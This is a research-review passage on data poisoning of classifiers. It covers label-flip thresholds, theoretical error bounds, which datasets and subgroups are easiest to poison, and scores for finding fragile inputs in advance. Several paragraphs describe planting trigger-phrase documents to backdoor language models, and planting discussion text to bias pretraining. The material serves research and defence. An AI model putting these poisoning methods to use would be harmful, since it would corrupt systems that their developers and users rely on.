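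Flipping more labels at random did not help much. On the census data, doubling or quadrupling the number of flips this way sharply reduced overall accuracy but did not make the chosen prediction any more likely to change.

The method is also useful when there is no attacker. Someone whose loan application is rejected by a linear classifier could ask for the smallest set of training labels that would have to change for the classifier to approve it, then check whether any of those labels are wrong. A later section discusses whether the size of this set can also be used to rank inputs by vulnerability.

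### Damaging the whole classifier

A recent experiment seems to show a threshold below which wrong labels do no harm. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to separate network attacks from benign traffic. The classifier is a simulated quantum circuit with four input features and 24 trainable parameters, but it minimises the hinge loss, as an SVM does. Before training, they relabelled some of the attacks as benign. Each time, they trained from five random starting points and chose one model using a validation set that also contained flipped labels.

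| Attack labels flipped | Share of all labels | Training labels, attack to benign | Test attacks missed by chosen model | Mean accuracy of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,134 to 866 | – | 85.5% |
| 56 (5%) | 2.8% | 1,078 to 922 | 0% | 86.8% |
| 113 (10%) | 5.7% | 1,021 to 979 | 0% | 90.2% |
| 170 (15%) | 8.5% | 964 to 1,036 | 38.7% | 76.4% |

With 5 or 10 per cent of the attack labels flipped, the chosen model still caught all 284 attacks in the test set. At 15 per cent, it missed more than a third of them. Ajmal and colleagues describe the change as abrupt, though they tested no rate between 10 and 15 per cent.

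Every flip changes an attack label to benign, so the flips also change the class balance. Attack is the more common label until about 134 flips, or 12 per cent of the attack labels, and then benign becomes more common. The collapse happens in the same interval. This could be a coincidence, but the experiment can't separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of a new majority. Retraining with both classes weighted equally would help to separate the two effects.

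The classifier was also unreliable without poisoning. On clean data, each of the five runs reached an accuracy of either about 92 or about 75 per cent. With 15 per cent of attack labels flipped, all five reached about 76 per cent. The wrong labels may have made an already fairly common bad outcome certain. If so, the threshold depends partly on this small circuit and its training.

Flipping 5 per cent of the labels can do serious damage if the attacker sees the model's parameters throughout training and chooses new flips in every round. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* reports that such an attack is enough to reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The 5 per cent limit applies to each round separately, so the attacker may tamper with more labels than that over a whole training run.

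### A threshold for reaching chosen weights

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive a threshold mathematically. Their attacker picks a set of weights w and injects examples so that training will end there. Let ε be the number of injected examples divided by the number of clean ones. For training to stop at w, the gradients must cancel:

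(average clean gradient) + ε × (average poison gradient) = 0

Now look only at the part of each gradient that points along w. With logistic loss and no weight penalty, an example with margin t contributes −t/(1 + exp(t)). This is lowest at t ≈ 1.28, where it equals about −0.278, so no injected example can cancel more than 0.278 units, however extreme it is. The attacker therefore needs

ε ≥ τ = (w · average clean gradient)/0.278

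If the attacker can inject examples with any features, crossing τ is also sufficient, as long as the numerator isn't zero. If the features are limited, such as pixel values that must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker may need to inject more examples. For neural networks too, crossing τ is necessary but may not be sufficient. The threshold applies only to injected examples, not to label flips.

As a test case, we can use the six points, leave out the offset, and suppose the attacker wants to replace f(x) = x with a rule that gets every point wrong.

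| Weights the attacker aims for | τ | Injected examples needed for six clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = −x | 6.4 | 39 |
| f(x) = −0.1x | 0.40 | 3 |
| f(x) = −0.01x | 0.04 | 1 |

All three rules make exactly the same predictions. One example at about 13, wrongly labelled −, is enough to produce the third rule, although that rule's scores are tiny. So τ is a threshold for reaching particular weights rather than a particular amount of error, and an attacker who only cares about predictions can aim for smaller weights. However, the injected example lies far outside the range of the clean data, where a simple check would find it.

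Lu and colleagues also ran attacks in two steps. They first altered a trained model's weights directly to reduce its accuracy, then searched for examples to inject that would make training produce those weights. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each step removed. "100% added" means one injected example for every clean one.

| Model and data | Loss from altered weights | τ | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
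|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

They conclude that poisoning becomes effective only above τ, but most of the damage here occurs far below it. For logistic regression, adding 10 per cent achieved nine tenths of the full loss when τ was 115 per cent. The formula isn't wrong, because the attack did not reach the exact weights. It just didn't have to. (The values of τ in the table come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower, and 10 per cent is still below that.)

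These numbers do not translate directly into counts of wrong labels either, because the attack changed the images, not their labels. Much of its strength also came from pixel values that no real image could have. When Lu and colleagues restricted the pixels to the range of the clean images, the loss fell from 63.8 points to 26.8.

### Limits that hold for any learning algorithm

Learning theorists also study how much error an attacker can force on even the best learning algorithm. In early work on malicious errors, including a 1993 paper by Kearns and Li, the attacker replaces a share β of the examples with anything, but does not know which input the classifier will face later.

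A small case shows the kind of limit that follows. Suppose one kind of message makes up a share ε of all mail, and no other message gives a clue to its label. The honest part of the training set contains it with frequency (1 − β)ε. If the adversary spends the whole budget on copies with the opposite label, the two labels become equally common when

β = ε/(1 + ε)

The learner can then only guess, and a wrong guess gives an error rate of ε. If the message makes up 10 per cent of mail, the adversary needs 9.1 per cent of the training set. An adversary who can choose honest copies of the message and flip their labels needs to flip only half of them, or 5 per cent of the training set, which agrees with the limit of two errors per flip in the previous section.

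Targeted poisoning is harder to resist. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) let the attacker see the test input before replacing a share η of the training examples. Their result depends on η and on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the available rules are by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For linear rules with an offset, d is the number of features plus one, so the two-feature mail filter has d = 3.

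If some available rule is perfect on clean data, the lowest error an algorithm can guarantee is of order dη. One algorithm keeps the error below a constant times dη for every such dataset by combining the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data. In the worst case, every algorithm's error is at least a smaller constant times dη, though the proof establishes this only up to an error of 1 per cent.

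The factor d arises because the attacker knows the target. Suppose there are d rare kinds of message, each making up a share η of the mail and each with a label unrelated to the others. A training set of n messages has about ηn examples of each kind, so the attacker can replace nearly all the examples of the target's kind. This works for any of the d kinds, though only one at a time, and together they make up dη of the mail. An attacker who didn't know the target could do this for only one kind. With d = 3 and η = 0.1 per cent, dη is 0.3 per cent, but this is only a rough scale because the constants are unknown.

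Usually no rule is perfect, and poisoning can then do more damage. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, measure the excess error, which is the error under attack minus the error of the best available rule without an attack. They prove that the lowest achievable excess is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger than dη when dη is small. Cutting the attacker's budget to a quarter only halves this excess, whereas it would quarter the error if a perfect rule existed.

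To reach this rate, the learning algorithm has to make some random choices. Suppose 10,000 readers each label the same newsletter, and each is equally likely to call it spam or legitimate. Any prediction of the next reader's label is wrong half the time. Now suppose an attacker knows the next reader's label and changes 100 of the 10,000 labels, or 1 per cent.

- If the classifier takes the majority of all 10,000 labels, the attacker can almost always push the majority to the wrong side, because the count is within 100 of an even split about 95 per cent of the time. The error rises from 50 to about 98 per cent.
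- If the classifier takes the majority of 101 labels drawn at random, the sample contains about one changed label on average, while chance alone moves the count by about five. The error rises only to about 58 per cent.

Chornomaz and colleagues extend the idea from one newsletter to general sets of rules. Their algorithm picks a rule at random, and a rule's probability falls exponentially as its training error rises, so a few changed labels can shift the probabilities only slightly. They also show that a suitable version keeps its guarantee when the attacker can see the random choices in advance.

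Their paper gives explicit constants for large enough training sets:

√(dη)/36 ≤ excess error ≤ 36·√(dη)·log(e/(dη))

The left side is an error that an attacker can force on any algorithm for some distribution of data. The right side is the most error that the paper's algorithm can have on any distribution. For the mail filter with d = 3 and η = 0.1 per cent, the left side is 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points. This lower limit applies when there are at least about 42,400 training examples, of which the attacker could change 42. The right side is about 13, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. It falls below 1 only when dη is under about 4 in a million, which for the mail filter means fewer than one changed example in 700,000.

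The bounds are better for showing how the damage scales than for predicting how many wrong labels a particular system can tolerate. They also describe worst cases, with data arranged to suit the attacker. Real classes may overlap less or have fewer isolated groups to target.

### Count or share?

The studies above measure the poisoning budget in different ways, so comparing their percentages directly can easily mislead. Ajmal and colleagues' 15 per cent is a share of the attack labels, equal to 8.5 per cent of the whole training set. Lu and colleagues divide the number of injected examples by the number of clean ones, so at 100 per cent, half of the combined data is injected.

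Even the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset may be a poor guide to their effect. In the earlier region of 100 examples split 60 to 40, 11 flips reverse the majority. If the dataset doubles and the region grows in proportion, the attacker needs 21 flips, so the share hardly changes. But if all the new examples fall elsewhere, 11 flips are still enough and the share has halved. For a classifier that follows local majorities, the effect depends on the number of wrong labels relative to the correct ones that compete with them. Dahme's relabelled trucks could therefore be a serious attack despite being few among all the recordings, because they made up a large share of the trucks.

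In theory, a fixed number of wrong labels should stop mattering as training sets grow. Hanneke and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody that a suitable learning algorithm can bring the error under targeted poisoning down to zero if a perfect rule exists and the attacker's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The new examples have to come from the same population as the test inputs, so that every common kind of input gains correct labels.

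An experiment on language models found that the effect of planted training documents depended on their number, not their share of the training text. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a made-up trigger phrase, then gibberish, to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The researchers trained three models for each combination of settings, 72 in all.

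The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 planted documents, but 250 were enough for every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up a far smaller share of its training data, about 0.00016 per cent. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack again succeeded after about the same number of planted documents.

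The experiment taught the models a new response to a phrase that clean text presumably almost never contains, so extra clean text did almost nothing to counteract the planted documents. It did not flip labels or move the boundary between ordinary inputs, so it does not show that 250 wrong labels will break any classifier. Correct labels on similar e-mails counteract a wrong label on an ordinary e-mail, and a larger dataset usually contains more of these correct labels. The closest parallel to the experiment is a kind of input with hardly any clean examples, where a few wrong labels can decide the prediction however large the rest of the dataset is. Anthropic also notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

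## Why are some datasets and subgroups easier to poison?

The same proportion of poisoned data can do much more damage on some datasets than on others. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added poisoned examples equal to 3 per cent of the training data to each of seven datasets. The error of a linear SVM rose by 2.4 percentage points on one dataset and by 33.1 on another. They tried four of the strongest known attacks, and these mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests that the differences come more from the data than from the choice of attack.

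### A limit for linear classifiers

Suya and colleagues work out the best attack exactly for a simple case. Each example has one input, x, which follows a bell curve in each of two equally common classes, with the same standard deviation σ. The attacker can inject up to ε poisoned examples per clean one, with either label, anywhere between −u and u. The classifier minimises the hinge loss, but its slope can only be 1 or −1, so training can only move the boundary or swap the labels it predicts on each side.

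The best attack puts every poisoned example at one end of the permitted range, with label + at −u and label − at u. If they all go to the same end, the boundary slides. If the attacker splits them evenly, the boundary stays put but the classifier may reverse. When the class centres are equally far from 0, it reverses if

ε(1 + u) ≥ L₋ − L₊

where L₊ is the correct classifier's average hinge loss on clean data and L₋ is the reversed classifier's. The left side is the loss that the poison adds for the correct classifier. The reversed classifier fits the poison perfectly, so it pays nothing there.

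Here is what the result gives for ε = 3 per cent.

| Class centres | σ | Clean error | Highest error without reversal | u needed for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 53 |
| −2 and 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 16.0% | 88 |
| −2 and 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 96 |
| −3 and 3 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.32% | 132 |

In the third row, an attacker who can place examples beyond 96 raises the error from 2.3 to 97.7 per cent, while one who can't adds almost no error. Wider separation and lower variance both raise this threshold. Sliding the boundary adds the most error in the bottom row, because few clean examples lie near 0 to hold the boundary in place, but the total error there is still the lowest.

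These thresholds overstate how safe a classifier is, because real training can also change the slope. When Suya and colleagues let the slope change in simulations, extreme poison flattened it, as the far label flips did in an earlier section. The error then rose gradually with u, without requiring a full reversal.

For linear classifiers in general they prove a bound:

error after poisoning ≤ L + ε·ℓ(S)

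Here L is the clean classifier's average loss on clean data. S is the width of the permitted set along the weight vector w, which is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x that a poisoned example may have. ℓ(S) is the loss on an example with margin −S, which is 1 + S for the hinge loss. The proof starts with the poisoned classifier's error, which is at most its loss on the clean data and therefore at most its total loss on clean and poisoned data. Training minimises that total, so the clean classifier's total is at least as high. The clean classifier's loss on any one poisoned example is at most ℓ(S).

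Separation and variance affect the bound through L, which is small when most examples have large margins. In the third row with u = 4, S is 8 and the bound is 0.08 + 0.03 × 9, or 35 per cent, while the exact answer is 2.4 per cent. The bound is also loose on real data. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the tightest version Suya and colleagues found allowed an error of 20.1 per cent, while the best attack reached 3.6 per cent. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting the damage.

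### Seven benchmark datasets

Suya and colleagues compare real datasets by projecting each one onto the clean classifier's weight vector. They then measure the distance between the class averages (Sep), the spread within classes (SD) and the width of the permitted set (Size). Rescaling the weights doesn't change the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size, and higher ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning. Enron is a collection of e-mails for spam filtering, and Adult is census income data.

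| Dataset | Clean error | Added error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate the three groups well, but clean error does not, since Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the hardest datasets to damage further. However, there are only seven datasets, two of them nearly the same, and two of the entries need careful interpretation.

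The Adult ratios cover only test examples that the clean classifier gets right. Over all test examples, Adult's Sep/SD is 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15. Suya and colleagues argue that the restricted version is the right one for predicting *added* error. This is reasonable, but it means that one of the seven fits only with a special rule. Dogfish is doubtful for another reason. The table's figure includes errors on the training data, and on test data alone the error rose from 0.8 to 31.8 per cent. The attackers could see the small test set, and the researchers think the attacks were fitted to it.

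Changing the permitted set directly gives better evidence of its effect. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1. When Suya and colleagues let the poisoned 1s and 7s use values up to 10, the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points, even though the clean data stayed the same. Real images don't have such pixels, but a spam filter that counts words without an upper limit has much the same problem.

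The ratios only partly explain how vulnerable neural networks are to poisoning. The team measured them on the features that feed the final layer. With similar small networks, CIFAR-10 had lower ratios than MNIST and attacks did more damage on it, as expected. But CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 had higher ratios than MNIST with a small network, and attacks still added more error on CIFAR-10 (13.7 points) than on MNIST (9.6 points). So the ratios may be of little use for comparing different kinds of model.

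### Which subgroups give way?

A dataset that resists poisoning overall can still contain vulnerable subgroups. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) attacked thousands of subgroups. They defined the difficulty of an attack as the smallest number of injected examples that made a linear SVM misclassify at least half of the subgroup, divided by the number of clean training examples.

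Their synthetic data had two features and two clusters of points, one per class. They varied the distance between the clusters and the share of randomly assigned labels, which gave 1,430 datasets. In each dataset, they split the points into 16 groups by location and targeted the negative examples in each group. The clean classifier already misclassified at least half of some groups, and excluding these left 12,317 groups.

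The attack first looks for a target classifier that misclassifies the group but has as little loss as possible on the clean data. It then injects examples, one at a time, that pull the trained classifier towards the target. For one group, the attack needed 87 injected examples with a good target and 647 with a poor one. The measured difficulties are therefore upper estimates, since a better target might lower the count.

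Nearly all groups in noisy or poorly separated data were easy to poison. In one such dataset, poisoning the hardest group took 70 injected examples for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5 per cent. Groups in well-separated data were harder to poison on average, but the difficulty varied much more. In one dataset, the number of injected examples needed ranged from about 5 to 36 per cent of the number of clean ones.

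Rose and colleagues then tested four possible predictors:

- the loss difference, which is how much more loss the target classifier has on the clean data than the clean classifier does
- the clean classifier's accuracy on the group
- its average loss on the group
- the group's size

Only the loss difference correlated strongly with difficulty. It can capture differences in difficulty that margin misses. For example, nine − examples in a vertical column, all one unit to the left of a vertical boundary, have the same margin. A straight boundary can tilt so that only the top example lands in the + zone. But it can cross the column only once, so to misclassify the middle example, it must also misclassify at least four others. Those four have correct labels, so misclassifying them raises the training loss.

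*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility* (2022), an interactive article by the same three researchers, gives examples of this from the synthetic data. A group at the edge of a cluster was easy to attack, while one in the middle took more than 800 injected examples.

Some of this correlation is expected, though. According to the theory behind the attack, it works faster when the loss difference is small, and the researchers used the same loss to pick the targets. The correlation might be weaker for a different attack.

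The census data gave similar results. After preparation, they had 57 features and 15,682 training examples, split equally between people earning above and below $50,000. Rose and colleagues formed groups of lower earners from up to three attributes, such as occupation and education, and attacked 2,736 of them. Loss difference again predicted difficulty, and the other three properties did not. The attack needed 1,490 injected examples for people who had never married but only 281 for divorced craft and repair workers, though the clean classifier classified everyone in both groups correctly.

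Among groups of similar size that the clean classifier got entirely right, attacks were also easier when a higher share of all people with the group's attributes earned *more* than $50,000. This makes sense, because those high earners already pull the boundary in the attacker's direction. The pattern was not a general rule, though, and difficulty still varied a great deal among groups where the share was between 20 and 30 per cent. Female clerical workers whose relationship status was "not in family" had a difficulty of 7 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for those listed as "unmarried".

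### Flexible models and small groups

A flexible decision boundary can bend to misclassify one subgroup without misclassifying its neighbours, which a straight boundary often can't do. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) argues that this flexibility makes larger models more exposed to attacks on subgroups.

A learner is called δ-local if its predicted probabilities for any single input differ by at most δ from its predictions across that input's subgroup. If δ is zero, the learner effectively gives one label to the whole subgroup. If it also minimises training errors, it will pick the subgroup's most common label, so flipping just over half of the labels reverses every prediction in the subgroup without changing any outside it.

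The formal theorem is weaker than this argument. It allows the attacker 2γn flips, twice the number of labels the group is expected to have, where n is the size of the training set and γ is the group's share of the population. The proof also does not cover the link from model size to locality, which rests on earlier evidence that large networks memorise more of their unusual training examples.

Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues flipped labels within one group at a time, in 1,626 runs over three datasets. In most of the results below, they flipped two thirds of the group's labels, so these results don't show what happens when only a few of a group's labels are wrong. They measured damage as the fall in accuracy on the group. With two thirds flipped, average damage was higher in the largest model than in the smallest, by 89 per cent on Adult, 45 per cent on CivilComments (internet comments classified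 as toxic or non-toxic) and 22 per cent on CelebA (photographs of celebrities). The CelebA gap may be smaller, because the paper's averages by group size imply a gap only about half as large.

The effect of model size depended on the size of the group. The next table gives the damage on CivilComments, in percentage points, for the four language models in order of size.

| Comments in the group | BERT Tiny | BERT Small | BERT Medium | DistilBERT |
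|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| 200 to 5,000 | 27 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| Over 5,000 | 84 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

Large groups were damaged about equally in every model, because their flipped labels make up a noticeable part of the whole dataset and affect even a rigid model. Damage to medium-sized groups varied more between models. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments about Buddhists, the damage was 2 points in BERT Tiny and 82 in BERT Medium. More capacity did not always mean more damage, as DistilBERT has more capacity than BERT Medium but was damaged slightly less.

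The smallest groups were barely damaged. The paper concludes that attacks on small groups of this kind seem infeasible, but that holds only when the attacker flips a fixed *share* of the labels. Flipping two thirds of the labels in the group of 314 took 209 flips and caused 48 points of damage on average over the four models. Flipping two thirds in a group of 5,541 comments took 3,694 flips and caused 79 points, so each flip did much more damage in the smaller group. Dahme's trucks were also a small group, and changing about a quarter of their labels was enough, so no single minimum size can apply everywhere.

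The damage also depended on how easily the model could identify the group. For groups of about 3 per cent of the training set, the largest model lost up to 80 points on Adult, where the input features directly include the group's attributes. It lost around 25 on CelebA, where a network has to infer hair colour or age from the photograph. The researchers suggest that a model can't treat a group separately if it can't identify it.

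The flexibility that makes a small group easier to poison can also protect the rest of the data. A flexible model may get the whole group wrong while its overall accuracy barely falls, as with Dahme's trucks. In a test on two-dimensional synthetic data in *Fragile Giants*, the boundary of a logistic regression hardly moved, while the boundary of a 300-unit network bent around the poisoned group.

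If the wrong labels are scattered instead, each one mainly affects the area around it. This fits the results of *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, where label flips reduced accuracy much less for a random forest than for logistic regression or a linear SVM, on both handwritten digits and clothing images. However, a forest also averages many trees, which would limit the damage even if each tree were no more flexible than a line.

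The models in *Fragile Giants* were small even for 2024, and the largest image network had 45 million parameters. More recent experiments with language models do not show a simple rise in vulnerability with size, though none repeats the subgroup test. In the previous section's experiment, the same number of planted documents worked at every model size. The full paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), also reports that the effect developed similarly during training at each size.

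*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that poisoning had a weaker lasting effect on larger models. The experimenters planted text in public discussions to make models prefer one named entity over another. Before further training, the shift was roughly the same across model sizes. Ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, then removed more of it from the larger models. About 40 per cent of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, compared with under 15 per cent at 1.3 billion. A model that easily learns a wrong association may also easily learn a correction, at least when later training supplies one.

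### Does low margin explain the differences?

Low margin is not the whole explanation, because removing the examples closest to the boundary did not make Enron harder to poison. Suya and colleagues removed the nearest 3 per cent, which produced the filtered version in the table above. The clean error fell from 2.9 to 0.2 per cent, but the attack still added 33.1 points, slightly more than before.

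Adding examples near the boundary made a dataset more vulnerable. In the data on 1s and 7s, the team replaced the examples farthest from the boundary with ten extra copies of the 3 per cent of correctly classified examples closest to it. The added error rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell, to 0.12, so the permitted set might explain the rise. But the experiment with brighter pixels reached the same Sep/Size with an added error of only 3.6 points. The examples near the boundary therefore probably account for much of the remaining rise, partly because the copies also went into the test set, where a small shift of the boundary misclassifies many of them at once.

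The two results are compatible. Sep/SD is a kind of average margin relative to the spread of the data, and filtering Enron left it at 1.18. Vulnerability to poisoning seems to depend on how far a typical example lies from the boundary compared with how far the poison can push the boundary. Removing a thin layer of the closest examples changes neither distance much.

Margin was a worse predictor of difficulty for subgroups. Rose and colleagues use a group's clean accuracy and clean loss as stand-ins for its average margin, and neither correlated significantly with difficulty on the synthetic or the census data. Two groups in one synthetic dataset had perfect clean accuracy, similar sizes and about the same distance from the boundary, yet one needed twice as many injected examples as the other. The test is slightly biased against margin because it left out the groups that the clean classifier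 mostly got wrong, which have the lowest margins. Even so, margin does little to predict which of the remaining groups will resist poisoning.

Size was no better a predictor in that study. Neither study separately measured local density, the number of training examples near a group. The closest measure was the share of high earners among similar people, but that reflects the mix of labels, not the number of examples.

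The most recent evidence concerns single inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, attacked chosen CIFAR-10 images by slightly altering 1 per cent of the training images, without changing any labels. They compared the clean network's final confidence in the correct class with how consistently networks classified the image throughout training, over 100 runs. The table shows attacks meant to make the network classify aeroplanes as birds.

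| Aeroplane images | Correct predictions during training | Final confidence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | 99.6% | 99.85% | 47% |
| Less consistent | 92.5% | 99.99% | 91% |

The images whose predictions had wavered during training were about twice as easy to attack, even though their final confidence was slightly *higher*. High confidence in the finished network therefore did not indicate safety. However, Xu and colleagues chose only less consistent images with a final confidence above 98 per cent. Because confidence hardly varied, the comparison can't show whether an aeroplane image classified with 55 per cent confidence would be easier to attack than one classified with 99 per cent.

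Consistency does not always predict how easy an image is to poison. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the same kind of attack, aimed at one particular class, succeeded against 66 per cent of the most consistent images and 25 per cent of the least consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since a network that has not learned a class properly gives inconsistent predictions for most of that class's images, whether or not they are easy to poison.

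## How can fragile regions be found in advance?

A designer could find the inputs that are easiest to poison by attacking each one, but each attack requires retraining the model at least once. Xu and colleagues, whose aeroplane images appeared in the previous section, try to predict how easy each input is to poison from models trained on clean data. They record how steady the predictions for an input are during training, and they estimate how far the finished model's weights would have to move for the model to assign the input a particular wrong class.

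### Steady and unsteady predictions

A designer can train a network M times from different random starting weights, for N passes through the training data (epochs) each time, and record the class it predicts for a test input after every epoch. The input's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these M × N predictions that match the true label. If the true label is unknown, the designer can use the dominant prediction score (DPS), which is the share of predictions that fall in the most frequently predicted class, whether or not that class is correct.

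Here are made-up predictions for three photographs of aeroplanes, from three runs of four epochs each. A stands for aeroplane, B for bird and S for ship.

| Photograph | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner on a runway | S A A A | A A A A | A A A A | 11/12 = 92% | 11/12 = 92% |
| Distant glider | B A B A | A B A A | B A A A | 8/12 = 67% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Jet seen head-on | B B B B | B B A B | B B B B | 1/12 = 8% | 11/12 = 92% |

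Every run ends with the glider classified correctly, so checking only the finished networks would reveal nothing unusual about it. EPA detects that the networks' predictions for the glider wavered earlier in training.

The airliner and the head-on jet have the same DPS, although the networks nearly always classify the jet as a bird. EPA can never be higher than DPS, so a low DPS always means a low EPA, but a high DPS may come from the networks consistently making the same mistake. Such mistakes were rare on CIFAR-10, where the most frequent prediction was correct for 99.55 per cent of the 2,000 test images with the highest DPS.

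### How well steadiness predicts an attack

Xu and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the training data and method and can alter 1 per cent of the training images, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. An attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the target image to the wrong class that the attacker chose. Their main attack, gradient matching, alters the images so that training on them moves the weights in roughly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

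They began with 100 aeroplane images and tried to make the classifier assign each one to each of the nine other classes, with eight training runs for each of these 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent. The attack worked every time for 58.67 per cent of the combinations, and less than 40 per cent of the time for 17.44 per cent of them.

To test whether EPA could predict these differences, the researchers computed it from 100 clean runs of 40 epochs each. They then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes, making 72,000 attacks in total. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 93.83 per cent of the time on low-EPA images and 47.28 per cent on high-EPA ones. Other classes left less room for a difference. Attacks on cats, for example, succeeded 92 per cent of the time even when aimed at the wrong class that was hardest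 to produce.

Some low-EPA images need no attack, because clean networks already give them the attacker's chosen class. This can't explain the gap for aeroplanes. A network gives an image only one class, so at most one of the nine attacks on it can target a class that a clean network already gives it. Leaving those attacks out would lower the 93.83 per cent only to about 93.

With smaller budgets, EPA distinguished more clearly between images. The table shows success rates for dogs, which are easy to poison at the standard budget.

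| Training images altered | High-EPA dogs | Low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 59% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 66% |

In a separate test with ten images per group, attacks that altered 0.1 per cent of the training set succeeded against low-EPA images 70 per cent of the time. Attacks on high-EPA images had a similar success rate, 72.5 per cent, but altered 5 per cent of the training set. For these images, the difference in EPA roughly offset a fifty-fold increase in altered data.

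EPA predicts attack success less well for ordinary images than these extremes suggest. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, the correlation with attack success was −0.144 for EPA and −0.095 for DPS. In a sample of that size, a correlation weaker than about 0.14 could easily be chance. The correlations were stronger for a different attack, bullseye polytope, at −0.511 for EPA and −0.390 for DPS.

The correlations are probably weak because only the steadiest images resist gradient matching. In the previous section's aeroplane-to-bird comparison, images with an average EPA of 92.5 per cent were already easy targets. In one test on another network design, VGG-13, the attack's success rate was 9 per cent for high-EPA images, 97 per cent for middling ones and 100 per cent for low ones. EPA seems to identify a small resistant group well but rank the remaining images poorly. It failed altogether on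 TinyImageNet, where Xu and colleagues computed it from only eight runs.

Some researchers recommend judging attacks by their success on the images that are hardest to poison, because an average over random targets makes an attack look stronger than it is. That makes sense for comparing attacks, but the worst case for a designer is the images that are easiest to poison, since an attacker who doesn't care which aeroplane gets misclassified will pick one of those.

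None of these attacks used a wrong label, so the results may not carry over to label flips. They plausibly could, because if an image's prediction varies without any attack, it should be easier to change by any method. But gradient matching adjusts hundreds of images to affect one target, whereas the effect of a label flip depends on which training images happen to resemble the target. A few flips might therefore change the prediction for an isolated image with steady predictions, even where gradient matching fails.

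An experiment in *Datamodels* (2022) could help to settle this. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the researchers found the wrong class with the highest average score across about 10,000 clean networks. They then mislabelled between 2 and 256 training images, trained 20 networks on each altered dataset, and estimated how many wrong labels would bring the test image's average margin down to zero. If low-EPA images needed the fewest wrong labels, EPA would be useful for label flips too, but nobody seems to have made this comparison.

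### How far the weights have to move

EPA gives each image a single score, but some wrong classes are much easier to produce than others. For pictures of ships, the average attack success rate ranged from 67 to 93 per cent depending on the wrong class.

Xu and colleagues therefore define a poisoning distance δ for each pair of an input and a wrong class. They start from a clean model's weights w and compute the gradient g of the loss on the input, using the wrong class as its label. A single step against this gradient changes the weights to

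w − ηg

and δ is the smallest step size η at which the model gives the input the wrong class. To find it, an algorithm doubles the step until the class changes, then repeatedly halves the interval between a step that is too small and one that is large enough. On CIFAR-10, one network's distances for all nine wrong classes took 1.3 seconds per image, and the calculation needs no training data.

The same step produces a specific set of weights that misclassify the input. Xu and colleagues use these weights to calculate a second score, τ, with the formula by Lu and colleagues from the section on how few labels are enough. τ is the lowest ratio of poisoned to clean examples at which training could stop at those weights, though an attacker may need a lower ratio to reach other weights that have the same effect.

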